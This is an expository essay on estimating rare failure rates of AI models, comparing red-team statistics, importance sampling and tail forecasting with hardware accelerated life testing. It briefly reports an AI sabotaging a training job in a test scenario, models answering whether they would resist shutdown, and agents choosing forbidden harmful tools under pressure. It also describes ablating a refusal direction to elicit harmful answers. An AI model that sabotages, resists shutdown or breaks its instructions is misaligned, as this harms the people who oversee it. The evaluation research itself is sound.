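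For the scenario in which Gemini 3.1 Pro sabotaged a training job, P(x) is the probability that a real session contains that backstory, those files and those messages. For the exact text, it is practically zero. Q(x) is the probability that the researchers would write this scenario rather than another. They arrived at it by reading transcripts and revising, and nobody can rerun that process a thousand times to count how often it produces the same scenario.

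Automated search has the same problem. A program that mutates prompts and keeps the successful ones makes each choice based on all the earlier responses, so the probability of its final prompt can rarely be computed. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) write in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* that automated red-teaming recovers extreme failures but "forfeits the probabilistic interpretation". *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) also distinguishes finding one failure from estimating its probability.

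Eshra and colleagues restore the probabilities by generating prompts with their own random process, which turns random numbers into strings of 40 tokens (words or pieces of words) from a small model's vocabulary. They then estimate how often such a prompt sets off a runaway response of at least 20,000 tokens. To reach rare cases, they run 1,000 prompts, keep the 10% with the longest responses, generate variations of those, and repeat. Each of these stages multiplies the probability by 0.1. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, about a third of the responses reached 20,000 tokens after three stages, which gave an estimate of 0.1³ × 0.335, or about 0.03%. This took 3,700 runs, and plain sampling would have produced about one such response in that many. For GPT-5.4 at its highest setting, the estimate was 1.3%.

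These probabilities are well defined, but they describe prompts that hardly any user would type. They also depend on the random process. The estimates changed by up to two orders of magnitude when the researchers took the vocabulary from a different small model. For example, the rate of endlessly repetitive responses from Qwen3.8-27B was 5% with one vocabulary and 0.09% with another. Eshra and colleagues offer their figures for comparing models and say that the figures are "not … estimates of deployment prevalence".

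Statistical estimation of rare failures works very well when the distribution of inputs is known, but nobody knows the distribution of what users ask of an agent. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) applies importance sampling to math word problems built from templates, which fix the probability of every problem. It measures error rates between 0.01% and 0.1% with a relative standard error of about 1%. Among models that all score above 99.9%, failure rates differ by a factor of up to 2.4.

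### Weighting categories instead of prompts

A developer who cannot weight individual prompts may still be able to use stratified estimation, which weights categories of prompts by their share of use, as in the example of the lawyer and the administrator.

Suppose hard cases make up 1 in 10,000 uses. A red team runs 1,000 of them, and the agent fails in 100. The developer also runs 1,000 ordinary cases and sees no failures.

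| Category | Share of use | Failures in tests | Estimated failures per million uses | 95% upper bound per million uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard cases | 0.01% | 100 of 1,000 | 10 | 12 |
| Ordinary cases | 99.99% | 0 of 1,000 | 0 | about 3,000 |

The hard cases contribute 10% of 1 in 10,000, or 10 failures per million. The ordinary cases produced no failures, but by the 3/n bound their rate could still be as high as 3,000 per million. They therefore account for nearly all of the upper bound on the total, which is about 3,010 per million. Ten thousand more red-team tests would barely change that figure. To bring the bound for ordinary cases down to 10 per million, the developer would need 300,000 ordinary tests without a failure.

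The red-team result gives a lower limit on the overall failure rate. Even if ordinary cases never fail, the hard cases produce between 8 and 12 failures per million, going by the Wilson interval. When the hard cases' share of real use is known, red-team tests can therefore show that an agent fails too often to release, but not that it fails rarely enough.

Even this lower limit requires the 1,000 tests to be a fair sample of the hard cases users produce. If the red team kept only the prompts that worked best, the 10% is too high and the limit no longer holds.

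### Many answers to one query

Testers can calculate the probability of a model's output, even though they lack probabilities for its inputs. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a response gives the exact probability of that response. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) uses this to estimate a query's elicitation probability, which is the chance that a sampled response to that query shows a given behavior.

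Testing a single answer per query can miss rare failures. Researchers put 313 harmful requests, without any jailbreak, to five chat models. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most likely answer, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each request, the model gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests.

Drawing 10,000 answers to every query takes a lot of compute, so Angell and colleagues built a less safe version of each model. They compared the model's internal activations on harmful and harmless prompts to find a direction associated with refusal, then partly removed that direction while the model ran. They sampled answers from this unsafe version, used a grader model to mark the harmful ones, and weighted each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one. If half of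 the unsafe version's answers are harmful, and each is 5,000 times less likely under the original model, the estimate is 0.5 × 1/5,000, or 1 in 10,000.

The weights become erratic if the unsafe version differs too much from the original. To limit this, the researchers mixed the two models' token probabilities and let the unsafe version write only the opening of an answer, with the original writing the rest. The two probabilities are equal after the opening, so they cancel in the weight.

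The method matched the estimates from plain sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 answers, whereas 500 ordinary answers would include no harmful answer about 95% of the time. The researchers checked their results against 10,000 ordinary samples per query, too few to confirm probabilities much below 1 in 10,000. Their estimate of 5 in a trillion for one request to Phi-4 is therefore almost impossible to verify.

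An unsafe version of a model can also fail in different ways from the original. *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, a forum post, describes a related method that mixes the original model with a second one that fails often, then extrapolates back to the original. A commenter gave a counterexample in which the original model's typical insult is "buffoon" and the second model's is "numbskull". As the mixture shifts toward the second model, "numbskull" becomes more common but "buffoon" does not, so the extrapolation misses the insult the original would use.

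The same mismatch would spoil an importance-sampling estimate. Suppose the original model produces the word "buffoon" once in 10,000 answers and the unsafe version once in a million. A batch of 500 unsafe answers will almost certainly not contain the word, and the estimate will be far too low. If the word does appear, that answer gets a weight of 100, and the estimate jumps to at least 100/500, or 20%. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls this problem under-coverage. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample only from the original model and shift the sampling budget toward partial answers that look likely to end in a failure.

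Angell and colleagues tested small chat models on single questions, without extended reasoning, and their method needs access to the model's weights. The method is harder to apply to agents. Corso and colleagues show that the importance weight for a session with many steps is the product of the probability ratios at each step. The probabilities of the environment's responses cancel because they are the same under both models, but those of the agent's choices do not. If the ratio at each of 50 steps is either 0.8 or 1.25, the product can range from about 0.00001 to 70,000, and a few sessions can determine the whole estimate. Angell and colleagues propose, but have not tested, an extension to longer conversations, which would also need a simulated user.

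Even an accurate elicitation probability describes only one query, so it is a poor guide to the deployment failure rate. Angell and colleagues had another model, Grok-3, reword requests without trying to make them more effective. For one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the original wording had an estimated elicitation probability of about 1 in a million on Phi-4. For the worst of its 25 rewordings, the estimate was 19%.

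### Extrapolating from the worst queries

Importance sampling also requires the tester to produce failures. Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* argues for methods that don't depend on finding inputs on which an AI behaves badly, because there may be too many possible inputs to search. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) developed a method that can work even when no test produces a failure. They measure how likely each query in a small evaluation set is to elicit the behavior, then use the highest probabilities to forecast how high they will go among many more queries.

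They convert each elicitation probability p into a score:

ψ = −log(−log p)

The score rises with p, and it spreads out very small probabilities that would otherwise all look like zero. Let S(ψ) be the share of queries that score above ψ. Jones and colleagues assume that for high scores, the logarithm of this share follows a straight line:

log S(ψ) = aψ + b

The assumption comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. Under fairly general conditions, the highest of many independent values follows one of three families of distributions. For one of these, the Gumbel distribution, the chance of exceeding a high score falls exponentially as the score rises, so the logarithm of that chance falls in a straight line. Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten highest scores in the evaluation set and call their approach the Gumbel-tail method.

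To forecast for n queries, they need the score Q(n) that one query in n exceeds. By definition S(Q(n)) = 1/n, so

log(1/n) = aQ(n) + b

−log n = aQ(n) + b

Q(n) = −(log n + b) / a

The slope a is negative, so Q(n) rises with n. The paper's printed solution has log n − b instead of log n + b, which appears to be a sign error. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives the version derived here. The score converts back to a probability through p = exp(−exp(−Q(n))).

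Suppose that in an evaluation set, one query in 100 has an elicitation probability above 0.01%, and one in 1,000 has one above 0.1%. A line through these two points has a ≈ −8.0 and b ≈ −22.4, and gives the following forecasts.

| Number of queries n | Elicitation probability that one query in n exceeds |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01% (measured) |
| 1,000 | 0.1% (measured) |
| 10,000 | 0.56% |
| 100,000 | 2.1% |
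| 1 million | 5.4% |
| 1 billion | 29% |

The sign matters because the printed formula would give 97% for the 1,000-query entry, rather than the 0.1% used to fit the line.

The same line supports other forecasts. The behavior frequency is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds some threshold. The aggregate risk is the chance of at least one failure when the model answers each of n queries once:

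1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

Aggregate risk can be high even when no single query is especially dangerous. If each of 10,000 queries has a 1 in 10,000 chance of eliciting a failure, the chance of at least one failure is about 63%.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method on chat models, mostly with requests for information about dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each of 19 substances, a model without safety training wrote 100,000 queries. To reduce computation, the researchers measured each query's probability of eliciting one fixed harmful sentence instead of sampling full answers. They used between 100 and 1,000 queries to forecast the highest such probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others.

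The log-normal method, used for comparison, fits a normal distribution to all the scores rather than a line to the top ten. The table gives average errors in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means a forecast was off by a factor of ten.

| Forecast | Gumbel-tail method | Log-normal method |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behavior frequency | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Aggregate risk, from 1,000 queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |

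An average error of 1.7 powers of ten is a factor of about 50. Jones and colleagues report that forecasts of the highest probability were within a factor of ten 72% of the time. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% were off by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average, a factor of more than 3,000. Most forecasts were thus quite good, but a substantial minority were useless. The average error fell from about 2.0 with 100 evaluation queries to 1.3 with 1,000.

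Underestimating risk is usually worse for safety than overestimating it. The Gumbel-tail method underestimated the highest probability 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the log-normal method.

In a smaller test closer to real use, the researchers sampled full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those that contained a key term. The average error was 0.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 1.5. The elicitation probabilities were high enough to measure with a few hundred samples, which makes errors of many orders of magnitude less likely.

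Jones and colleagues also forecast choices that resemble an agent's misbehavior. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 100,000 different system prompts and asked it multiple-choice questions, such as whether it would resist a temporary shutdown. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned answer were off by an average of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. The model took no action in these tests, and the researchers caution that its answers may not reflect its behavior on open-ended prompts.

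None of these tests extrapolates as far as a real deployment would require. The simulated deployments were at most 1,000 times as large as the evaluation sets, while a billion real queries would be a million times as many as 1,000 test queries.

### The same distribution in testing and use

All of these forecasts assume that the test queries and the deployment queries come from one distribution. Jones and colleagues state this assumption openly and did not study what happens when it fails. Angell and colleagues relied on it too. They pooled 7,725 reworded requests, put 30% at random into an evaluation set, and used it to forecast the other 70%. If F(τ) is the share of evaluation queries with an elicitation probability of at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new queries exceeds τ is

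1 − F(τ)ⁿ

The forecasts were close. However, the data had only 309 original requests with 25 rewordings each, so a random split of the rewordings would put versions of nearly every request on both sides. Real users also ask questions that no evaluation set contains in any wording. Without a fitted tail, the formula also gives zero probability to anything above the highest value in the evaluation set.

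Even when all the prompts come from a single distribution, the forecast can fail if the tail isn't straight. Schwarzer and Niekum applied the Gumbel-tail method to real user prompts marked as toxic, and forecast the highest probability that a chat model would begin its response with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested, which had between 270 million and 32 billion parameters. In one example, which they chose to show a large error, they used 250 prompts to forecast for 2,050 others from the same pool, and the forecast was too low by a factor of about 60.

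They trace the errors to several causes. Random noise in the top ten scores tends to raise the forecast, which may help explain why Jones and colleagues saw more overestimates than underestimates. A curved tail can raise or lower it. Missing a rare kind of failure-prone input in the evaluation set lowers it. Suppose that one query in 10,000 is of a kind that makes the model fail half the time. These queries add 50 failures per million, but an evaluation set of 1,000 has only about a 10% chance of containing one. If it contains none, the line describes only the other queries, and its fit doesn't show that anything is missing.

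Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model until the straight line predicts its worst scores well, instead of changing the forecast. This cut the squared error by a factor of about 60 in a game where a language model must keep a password secret, and by a factor of 14 for an agent that crosses a grid with occasional traps. They warn that a model trained against a risk score may lower the score without becoming safer.

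Two distributions can provably be almost identical by standard measures and still differ by any amount in their extremes, once the deployment is large enough. Showing that test prompts look like real ones on average therefore doesn't justify a developer's assumption that their extremes match. Attackers who adapt to the model make this problem worse.

A line fitted to red-team prompts forecasts what a larger red team of the same kind would find. To forecast failures in use, a developer has to fit the line to a sample of real queries, which Jones and colleagues suggest taking from past usage or a small beta test. Such a sample can still miss new kinds of use that appear after release.

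## How does accelerated life testing convert failures under stress into failures in normal use?

Hardware engineers also see too few failures in ordinary tests, so they make products fail sooner. In accelerated life testing, they run a product harder than its users will, or under harsher conditions, and use a mathematical model to convert the failure times to those expected in normal use. Escobar and Meeker (2006), in *A Review of Accelerated Test Models*, give the example of a communications satellite, whose builders may have eight months to test parts that must last 10 or 15 years.

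The conversion can work well when engineers know which process makes the product fail and how the harsher conditions affect that process. Otherwise, the prediction can be wrong by a factor of ten even if the test runs perfectly.

### Ways to make a product fail sooner

Use-rate acceleration means using the product more often. A bearing in a certain washing machine has a median life of 12 years at eight loads a week. At 112 loads a week, 14 times as many, the median falls to about 10 months. This assumes that a bearing survives the same number of loads however quickly the loads follow one another. The assumption fails for a toaster that has no time to cool between cycles, and for some photocopier parts, which last for more copies when the machine prints faster.

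Products also deteriorate while idle. A machine that washes constantly for ten months undergoes 12 years' worth of wear but only ten months' worth of rust. Meeker, Sarakakis and Gerokostopoulos (2013) list ignoring idle time among the pitfalls of use-rate tests.

Aging acceleration speeds up the chemistry inside the product. For example, higher temperature or humidity can make a glued joint weaken sooner. Stress acceleration raises the load on the product, such as voltage or pressure. A unit fails when its strength drops below the load on it, so a higher load makes it fail sooner. Some conditions do both. Raising the voltage across insulation can speed up a damaging reaction and also increase the load on the insulation.

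A condition that engineers raise above its normal level to produce failures sooner is a stress variable.

### The acceleration factor

Engineers distinguish a failure from its failure mechanism, which is the process that causes it, such as corrosion or the growth of a crack. NIST's *Assessing Product Reliability*, a chapter of an engineering statistics handbook, defines true acceleration as the case in which high stress produces the same failures as normal use, only faster. The stress then shortens every failure time by the same ratio, the acceleration factor (AF):

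time to failure in use = AF × time to failure in the test

Suppose 2% of units fail within 1,000 hours of testing, and the acceleration factor is 78. Then 2% of units will fail within 78,000 hours of normal use, or nearly nine years.

The factor converts times, and dividing the 2% by 78 can give a badly wrong answer. The share of units that fail in their first 1,000 hours of use equals the share that fail in the first 1,000/78, or about 13, hours of the test. If units fail at a constant rate throughout their lives, that share is about 2%/78, or 0.026%. If they wear out, so that the share of failed units grows with the square of time, it is about 2%/78², or 0.0003%. Only when the failure rate is constant can engineers simply write

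failure rate in use = failure rate in the test / AF

### The Arrhenius relationship

To calculate an acceleration factor, engineers need a formula that connects stress to the speed of the failure mechanism. For temperature they usually take the one that Svante Arrhenius found by experiment in the late 1800s:

reaction rate = γ · exp(−Ea / kT)

Here T is the temperature in kelvins (the Celsius temperature plus 273.15), and k is Boltzmann's constant, 8.617 × 10⁻⁵ electronvolts (eV) per kelvin. Ea is the activation energy, the minimum energy needed to start the reaction, and γ is a constant that depends on the material.

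If a unit fails once the reaction has gone a certain distance, its time to failure is inversely proportional to the reaction rate. With C as another constant,

t = C · exp(Ea / kT)

The acceleration factor is the time to failure in use divided by the time to failure under stress, so C cancels:

AF = exp(Ea / kT_use) / exp(Ea / kT_stress)

AF = exp[(Ea/k)(1/T_use − 1/T_stress)]

Suppose a component runs at 55°C (328.15 K) in use and at 125°C (398.15 K) in the test. The difference between the reciprocals of the kelvin temperatures is 0.000536. Dividing this by k gives 6.22, so the acceleration factor is exp(6.22 × Ea), with Ea in electronvolts.

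| Activation energy | Acceleration factor | Normal use equivalent to 1,000 test hours |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 eV | 22 | 2.6 years |
| 0.7 eV | 78 | 8.9 years |
| 0.9 eV | 269 | 31 years |

An error of 0.2 eV in the activation energy changes the predicted life by a factor of about 3.5. The effect grows with the gap between the test and use temperatures. In NIST's example, with use at 25°C and testing at 125°C, the acceleration factor is 133 for an activation energy of 0.5 eV and 17,597 for 1.0 eV.

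A single activation energy is a simplification, because materials often degrade in several chemical steps, each with its own. The formula then works only if one slow step controls the pace of the rest. Escobar and Meeker call this a strong assumption that engineers can rarely verify completely, and they prefer the term "quasi-activation energy". The Arrhenius relationship still has a long record of success for some products. They quote the statistician Wayne Nelson as saying that motor insulation data that do not fit it "are suspect rather than the relationship".

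### The Eyring and inverse power relationships

Henry Eyring later gave reaction rates a basis in physical theory. In its usual form, his relationship multiplies the Arrhenius rate by Tᵐ, where T is absolute temperature and m is a small number, often between 0 and 1. The extra term makes little difference in practice. Escobar and Meeker work through an electronic device that runs at 90°C in use and 160°C in the test, with an activation energy of 1.2 eV. The acceleration factor is 491 under Arrhenius and 586 under Eyring with m = 1. An engineer who estimates the activation energy from test data gets a lower value with m = 1, which offsets most of this 19% difference.

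The Eyring relationship is more useful for tests that combine temperature with another stress, such as humidity or voltage. If the effect of one stress doesn't depend on the level of the other, their factors multiply, so a factor of 78 from temperature and 10 from humidity would give 780. If the effects depend on each other, the formula needs interaction terms. According to NIST, the general version has five unknown parameters for two stresses and two more for each further stress.

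Adding terms to a formula can make it fit the stress-test data better but predict failures in normal use less accurately. In a test of light-emitting diodes (LEDs) at high temperature and current, analysts added an interaction term because it improved the fit. The resulting formula predicted that the LEDs would fail sooner in normal use than they had under stress.

For voltage and pressure, engineers mostly use the inverse power relationship. It follows from a simple picture of insulation whose strength declines with age as δ · t^(−1/n), where δ is a constant. The insulation fails when its strength has fallen to the applied voltage stress V:

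δ · t^(−1/n) = V

t = (δ/V)ⁿ

AF = (V_stress / V_use)ⁿ

Escobar and Meeker apply this to insulation for electrical generators, designed to operate at 120 volts per millimeter. Engineers tested 15 samples at each of five levels between 170 and 220 volts per millimeter for 6,480 hours (nine months). The estimated exponent n was 9, so the acceleration factor at the lowest test level was (170/120)⁹, or about 23, and nine months of testing at that level represents about 17 years of normal use. With an exponent of 7, the factor would be about 11 and the test would represent 8.5 years. With an exponent of 11, the factor would be about 46 and the test would represent 34 years.

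### What justifies the extrapolation

Every accelerated test extrapolates beyond the conditions that engineers have tested. Escobar and Meeker cite R. A. Evans, who argued in 1977 that engineers can't justify such a test just by calling it "the only game in town". In 1991 Evans called acceleration factors of 10 "not unreasonable" but dismissed much larger ones as mostly "figments of the imagination". Most of the factors calculated above are suspect by that standard.

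The product must fail by the same mechanism in the test and in use. Engineers can check this by examining the failed units and by comparing the spread of failure times across stress levels. True acceleration divides every failure time by the same number, so the ratio of late to early failure times stays the same at every stress level. NIST notes that probability plots of data from different stress levels should then form roughly parallel lines.

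If the spread changes with stress, no single acceleration factor exists. The Weibull distribution, a common model of lifetimes, has a scale, which sets the typical life, and a shape, which sets how closely failures cluster around it. Suppose the scale is 1,000 hours and the shape is 2 in the test, while in use the scale is 50,000 hours and the shape is 1. The time by which half the units fail is then 42 times as long in use as in the test, but the time by which the first 1% fail is only five times as long. A manufacturer who applied the factor of 42 to early failures would expect them much later than they occur. In metal fatigue, failure times are often more spread out at low stress. *Likelihood-Based Regression for Weibull Accelerated Life Testing Model Under Censored Data* (Konar, Jat and colleagues, 2026) accounts for such changes by letting both shape and scale vary with temperature and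 voltage.

Engineers also need to know the form of the relationship between stress and life, from physics or from long experience with similar products, because the test data alone often can't settle it. Escobar and Meeker used data from a fatigue test of metal springs to estimate how many compressions it would take for 10% of the springs to fail. The estimate is 900 million if the logarithm of life falls linearly with the logarithm of the compression distance, as the inverse power relationship implies, but 84 million if it falls linearly with the distance itself. The first formula fit the data better, but the second could not be ruled out. The engineers preferred the first because of their experience with similar materials.

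Engineers test at several stress levels because a single level can't show how a product's lifetime changes with stress. For one electronic device meant to operate at 10°C, they tested units at four temperatures.

| Temperature | Units tested | Units that failed |
|---|---|---|
| 10°C | 30 | 0 |
| 40°C | 100 | 10 |
| 60°C | 20 | 9 |
| 80°C | 15 | 14 |

Engineers can use the three higher temperatures to check whether the failure times follow the Arrhenius formula. The 10°C test adds little, because even with no failures among its 30 units, the share that fails in that time could still be as high as about 10%. The generator insulation test had the same problem, with all 15 samples failing at the highest voltage and none at the lowest. Accelerated tests usually produce the fewest failures under the conditions closest to normal use, where engineers most need to check the formula.

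Finally, the engineers must know the conditions of use. With an activation energy of 0.7 eV, a component that runs at 65°C instead of 55°C has an acceleration factor of 37 instead of 78, which halves its predicted life. The engineers also need the distribution of operating temperatures, not just the average, much as a software tester needs an operational profile. If half the units run at 45°C and half at 65°C, the hotter half produces about 82% of the failures, and the overall rate is 27% higher than if every unit ran at 55°C. These figures hold while each unit's failure rate is constant and few units have failed.

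### Failures that only the test produces

High stress can create failure mechanisms that never occur in use. Engineers tested a plastic insulation for electromagnets at five voltage levels, from 100 to 361 kilovolts per millimeter, although the system would operate at 50. The results at the four lower levels lay close to a straight line on logarithmic axes. The results at the highest level did not fit the line, probably because heat built up in the insulation faster than it could escape, and Escobar and Meeker left them out. They also left out the LEDs tested at 130°C and the higher current, where a new kind of failure had appeared. Engineers who had included those LEDs got physically impossible estimates of life in normal use.

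Dropping data because they don't fit a formula is risky, since the formula may be wrong. Dropping them is easier to defend when someone can identify a different mechanism that caused those failures, as the insulation engineers thought they could.

### Failures that the test hides

The opposite error is more dangerous because it makes a product look safer than it is. A mechanism that causes failures in normal use may respond only weakly to the test stress. Other mechanisms then cause most of the test failures, or destroy the units before it can act. NIST warns that a single acceleration factor is unlikely to apply to more than one failure mechanism.

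Suppose a component can fail in two ways, each at a constant rate. One is a chemical reaction that speeds up with heat and has an activation energy of 0.9 eV. The other is a voltage breakdown that heat does not affect. To predict the failure rate at 55°C, engineers test 100 units for 1,000 hours at 125°C and normal voltage. They replace each unit as it fails, so the test totals 100,000 unit-hours.

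| | Chemical reaction | Voltage breakdown | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures per million hours in use | 0.5 | 5 | 5.5 |
| Acceleration factor | 269 | 1 | |
| Failures per million hours in the test | 135 | 5 | 140 |
| Expected failures in the test | 13.5 | 0.5 | 14 |

Voltage breakdown causes 91% of the failures in use but under 4% of those in the test. The test has a 61% chance of containing no voltage breakdown. If the engineers divide the total test rate by 269, they predict about 0.5 failures per million hours, when the true rate is 5.5.

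Testing at a second temperature would help, but not enough. At 85°C the total rate would be about 12 failures per million hours. Even if the engineers knew the rates at both temperatures exactly, an Arrhenius line through them would predict 1.3 failures per million hours at 55°C, about a quarter of the true rate. Testing at a third temperature could reveal that the rates don't follow a straight line, but 100,000 hours at 85°C would produce only about one failure, too few to detect the curve.

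If the engineers know that voltage breakdown is possible, they would do better to treat each mechanism separately. Heat doesn't accelerate voltage breakdown, so for that mechanism 100,000 test hours count as only 100,000 hours of normal use. By the 3/n bound, a test with no voltage breakdowns is consistent with a rate of up to 30 per million hours. The test therefore can't support the prediction of 0.5, however many chemical failures it produces.

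The same stress can also speed up some failure mechanisms more than others. Repeated heating and cooling cracks materials, and engineers often model the acceleration factor as the ratio of the temperature swing in testing to the swing in normal use, raised to a power. Escobar and Meeker report powers of about 2 for some metals and about 5 for the plastic around integrated circuits. Doubling the temperature swing would age the metal about 4 times as fast and the plastic about 32 times as fast, even if both are in the same device.

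This is one reason accelerated life tests suit components better than complete systems. The National Research Council's *Reliability Growth* (2015), a report on US defense equipment, recommends the tests mainly where one failure mechanism dominates and depends on one type of stress.

### Test units and conditions unlike the field

Even with the right mechanism and formula, the tested units may differ from those customers buy. Early tests may use prototypes or a pre-production batch, which may have been made more carefully than later units or have defects that the factory has since eliminated. An acceleration factor corrects only for the difference in stress, so any error caused by these differences between units remains.

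Laboratories also usually hold conditions constant, whereas equipment in the field heats up, cools down, gets wet and sits unused. Escobar and Meeker expect field data to vary more than laboratory data for most products, and they recommend comparing the two. Meeker and Escobar (1998) had already warned in *Pitfalls of accelerated testing* that predicting life at moderate conditions from tests at harsher ones raises "serious concerns", even with a physics-based model.

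### Tests meant only to find weaknesses

Highly accelerated life testing (HALT) has a similar name but a different purpose, which is to find weaknesses in a design. Engineers test a few units, often early in the design process, raising the temperature and vibration until something breaks. They may also switch rapidly between hot and cold. They then look for the cause of each failure and decide whether to change the design.

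Engineers don't normally estimate a field failure rate from highly accelerated life testing (HALT). The National Research Council states that HALT results are "not intended for reliability assessment", because the tests are short and the stresses extreme. Escobar and Meeker say that predicting field performance from HALT data is also very risky because engineers use the results to change the product.

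A failure in HALT may not indicate a real weakness. Escobar and Meeker recount a case from Nelson in which a company spent heavily to remove a failure that would never have occurred in use. Engineers therefore have to investigate whether normal conditions could cause each failure.

Some people nevertheless treat survival in such a test as proof of reliability. Thomas examines this practice in *A Statistical Perspective on Highly Accelerated Testing*, written for Sandia, a US national laboratory. In extreme cases, engineers test a few units at one very high stress, see no failures and claim a specific level of reliability in normal use.

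If ten units all survive the test, the 95% upper bound on the probability of failure at that stress is 26%. To claim a failure probability below 0.1% in normal use, the engineers must assume that failure is at least 260 times less likely in normal conditions than at that stress. That assumption might be reasonable for a well-understood failure mechanism, but a test at one stress level provides no evidence for it.

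Collins, Freels and colleagues (2013) look for ways to combine tests that find defects with tests that predict reliability, to get better products at lower cost.

### Calibrating with field failures

When engineers don't know enough about the conditions of use, they can sometimes use records of actual failures instead. In *Using Accelerated Life Tests Results to Predict Product Field Reliability*, Meeker, Escobar and Hong (2009) fit a model that relates a product's life-test results to its field data, such as warranty returns. They then use the model to predict field failures of a new product from its own life tests. Their example is a newly designed product with two kinds of failure.

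This method uses evidence from an earlier product to fill in some of what is unknown about how the new one will be used. It could also work for AI models if the relation between test and field failures stays stable across versions. Meeker and colleagues assume that the new product will operate in the same environment as the old one. If customers use the new product outdoors, or twice as often, the old warranty returns no longer show how test results relate to failures in normal use.

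## Is there a stable ratio between adversarial-test and production failure rates?

Engineers can divide a component's failure rate at 125°C by 78 to estimate its failure rate in normal use because they know how heat causes the failures. A similar number for red-teaming would let developers convert a red-team failure rate into an expected production rate. The best data for checking whether such a number exists cover four OpenAI chat models. In these data, the red-team rate is between 44 and about 1,300 times the production rate, and for some kinds of failure this ratio changes severalfold from one model to the next.

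For a ratio to also hold for new models, the test would need a variable equivalent to temperature, and researchers have suggested several candidates.

### What could play the part of temperature

*Statistical Perspectives on Reliability of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Hong, Lian and colleagues, 2021) examines which standard ways of accelerating a test suit AI. Software usually doesn't age, so accelerating aging doesn't help, and temperature and voltage don't apply. The remaining methods are using the system more often, giving it harder inputs and putting it in a harsher environment. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) extends the same scheme to AI agents.

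Use-rate acceleration carries over most easily. Hong and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that covers 200 miles a day instead of 20, and so should show its failures ten times sooner. A developer who runs 10,000 copies of an agent does the same thing. The acceleration factor is the ratio of the two rates of use, so it doesn't have to be estimated. But it only converts calendar time. The failure rate per mile or per session stays the same, so the factor can't turn a red-team failure rate into a deployment failure rate. A thousand fresh sessions run in one afternoon also miss failures that take months to develop, such as those caused by accumulated notes, expired passwords or redesigned websites.

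Input-data acceleration is close to what red teams already do. Hong and colleagues suggest testing a facial recognition system on identical twins, or on noisy or deliberately manipulated images. But if the system confuses twins because their faces are too alike, and fails in ordinary use because the lighting is bad, the twin test measures the wrong failure mechanism, and no acceleration factor can convert its failure rate into the rate in ordinary use.

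Environment acceleration puts the system in conditions it wasn't trained for. For agents, Pan and colleagues include tool faults, corrupted memory and planted content meant to mislead the agent. Tool faults are the most promising of these, because they also happen in ordinary use and developers can count them. Suppose a tool times out on 1% of calls in use, and testers raise this to 20%. The test multiplies the resulting failures by 20 if each timeout has the same chance of making the agent fail, but by 400 if the agent fails only after two independent timeouts in a row. Testers could find out which pattern holds by running the agent at timeout rates of 5%, 10% and 20%, much as engineers test at several temperatures.

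Pan and colleagues have a different aim for such tests, which is to see how an agent degrades and whether its operators can detect, contain and recover from the failure. Neither paper derives an acceleration factor for an agent. Hong and colleagues call modeling that factor "the key step" and leave it to later work.

Pan and colleagues describe other researchers' accelerated laboratory test of an image classifier. Testers added adversarial noise to the images and used the size of the noise as the stress variable. This gives a proper numerical scale, but ordinary photographs contain no adversarial noise, so normal use is at zero on that scale. In normal use, the classifier's errors come from blurred or unusual pictures, and testers can measure those errors directly without extrapolating.

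### Attempts at a scale of difficulty

Red-teaming lacks a measurable scale of adversarial difficulty with a known relation to failure. Several experiments have varied something that might work as such a scale.

In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, Broadwater (2026) sent each prompt to chat models many times and varied the decoding temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words. For Gemma 3N, a small model, the failure rate rose from 5.5% at temperature 0 to 6.8% at 0.7 and 7.6% at 1.0. Temperature therefore looks like a weak stress variable, with an acceleration factor of at most 1.4.

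The pattern did not hold in the main experiment, which used 90 other prompts and four models. Failure rates were roughly the same at temperatures 0 and 0.8 for three models, including Gemma, and fell from about 8% to about 3% for GPT-OSS-20B. Most of GPT-OSS-20B's failures at temperature 0 were gibberish rather than harmful answers, so it may only have produced less gibberish at 0.8. The choice of prompts mattered more than the temperature. At temperature 0, Gemma failed on 5.5% of responses to the first set of prompts and 19.5% of responses to the second.

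Broadwater also multiplies the failure rate by the number of queries to get the expected number of failures in deployment. For Gemma this gives 19,504 failures per 100,000 queries, which would be accurate only if users all sent prompts like the 90 in the test.

*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) tests agents under increasing workplace pressure. In each of 5,874 tasks, an agent can choose a safe tool, which always returns an error, or a harmful one that its instructions forbid. If the agent keeps choosing the safe tool, messages raise the pressure in up to 12 steps, for example with tighter deadlines or scarcer resources. Harmful choices became more common as the pressure rose, but at different rates for different models.

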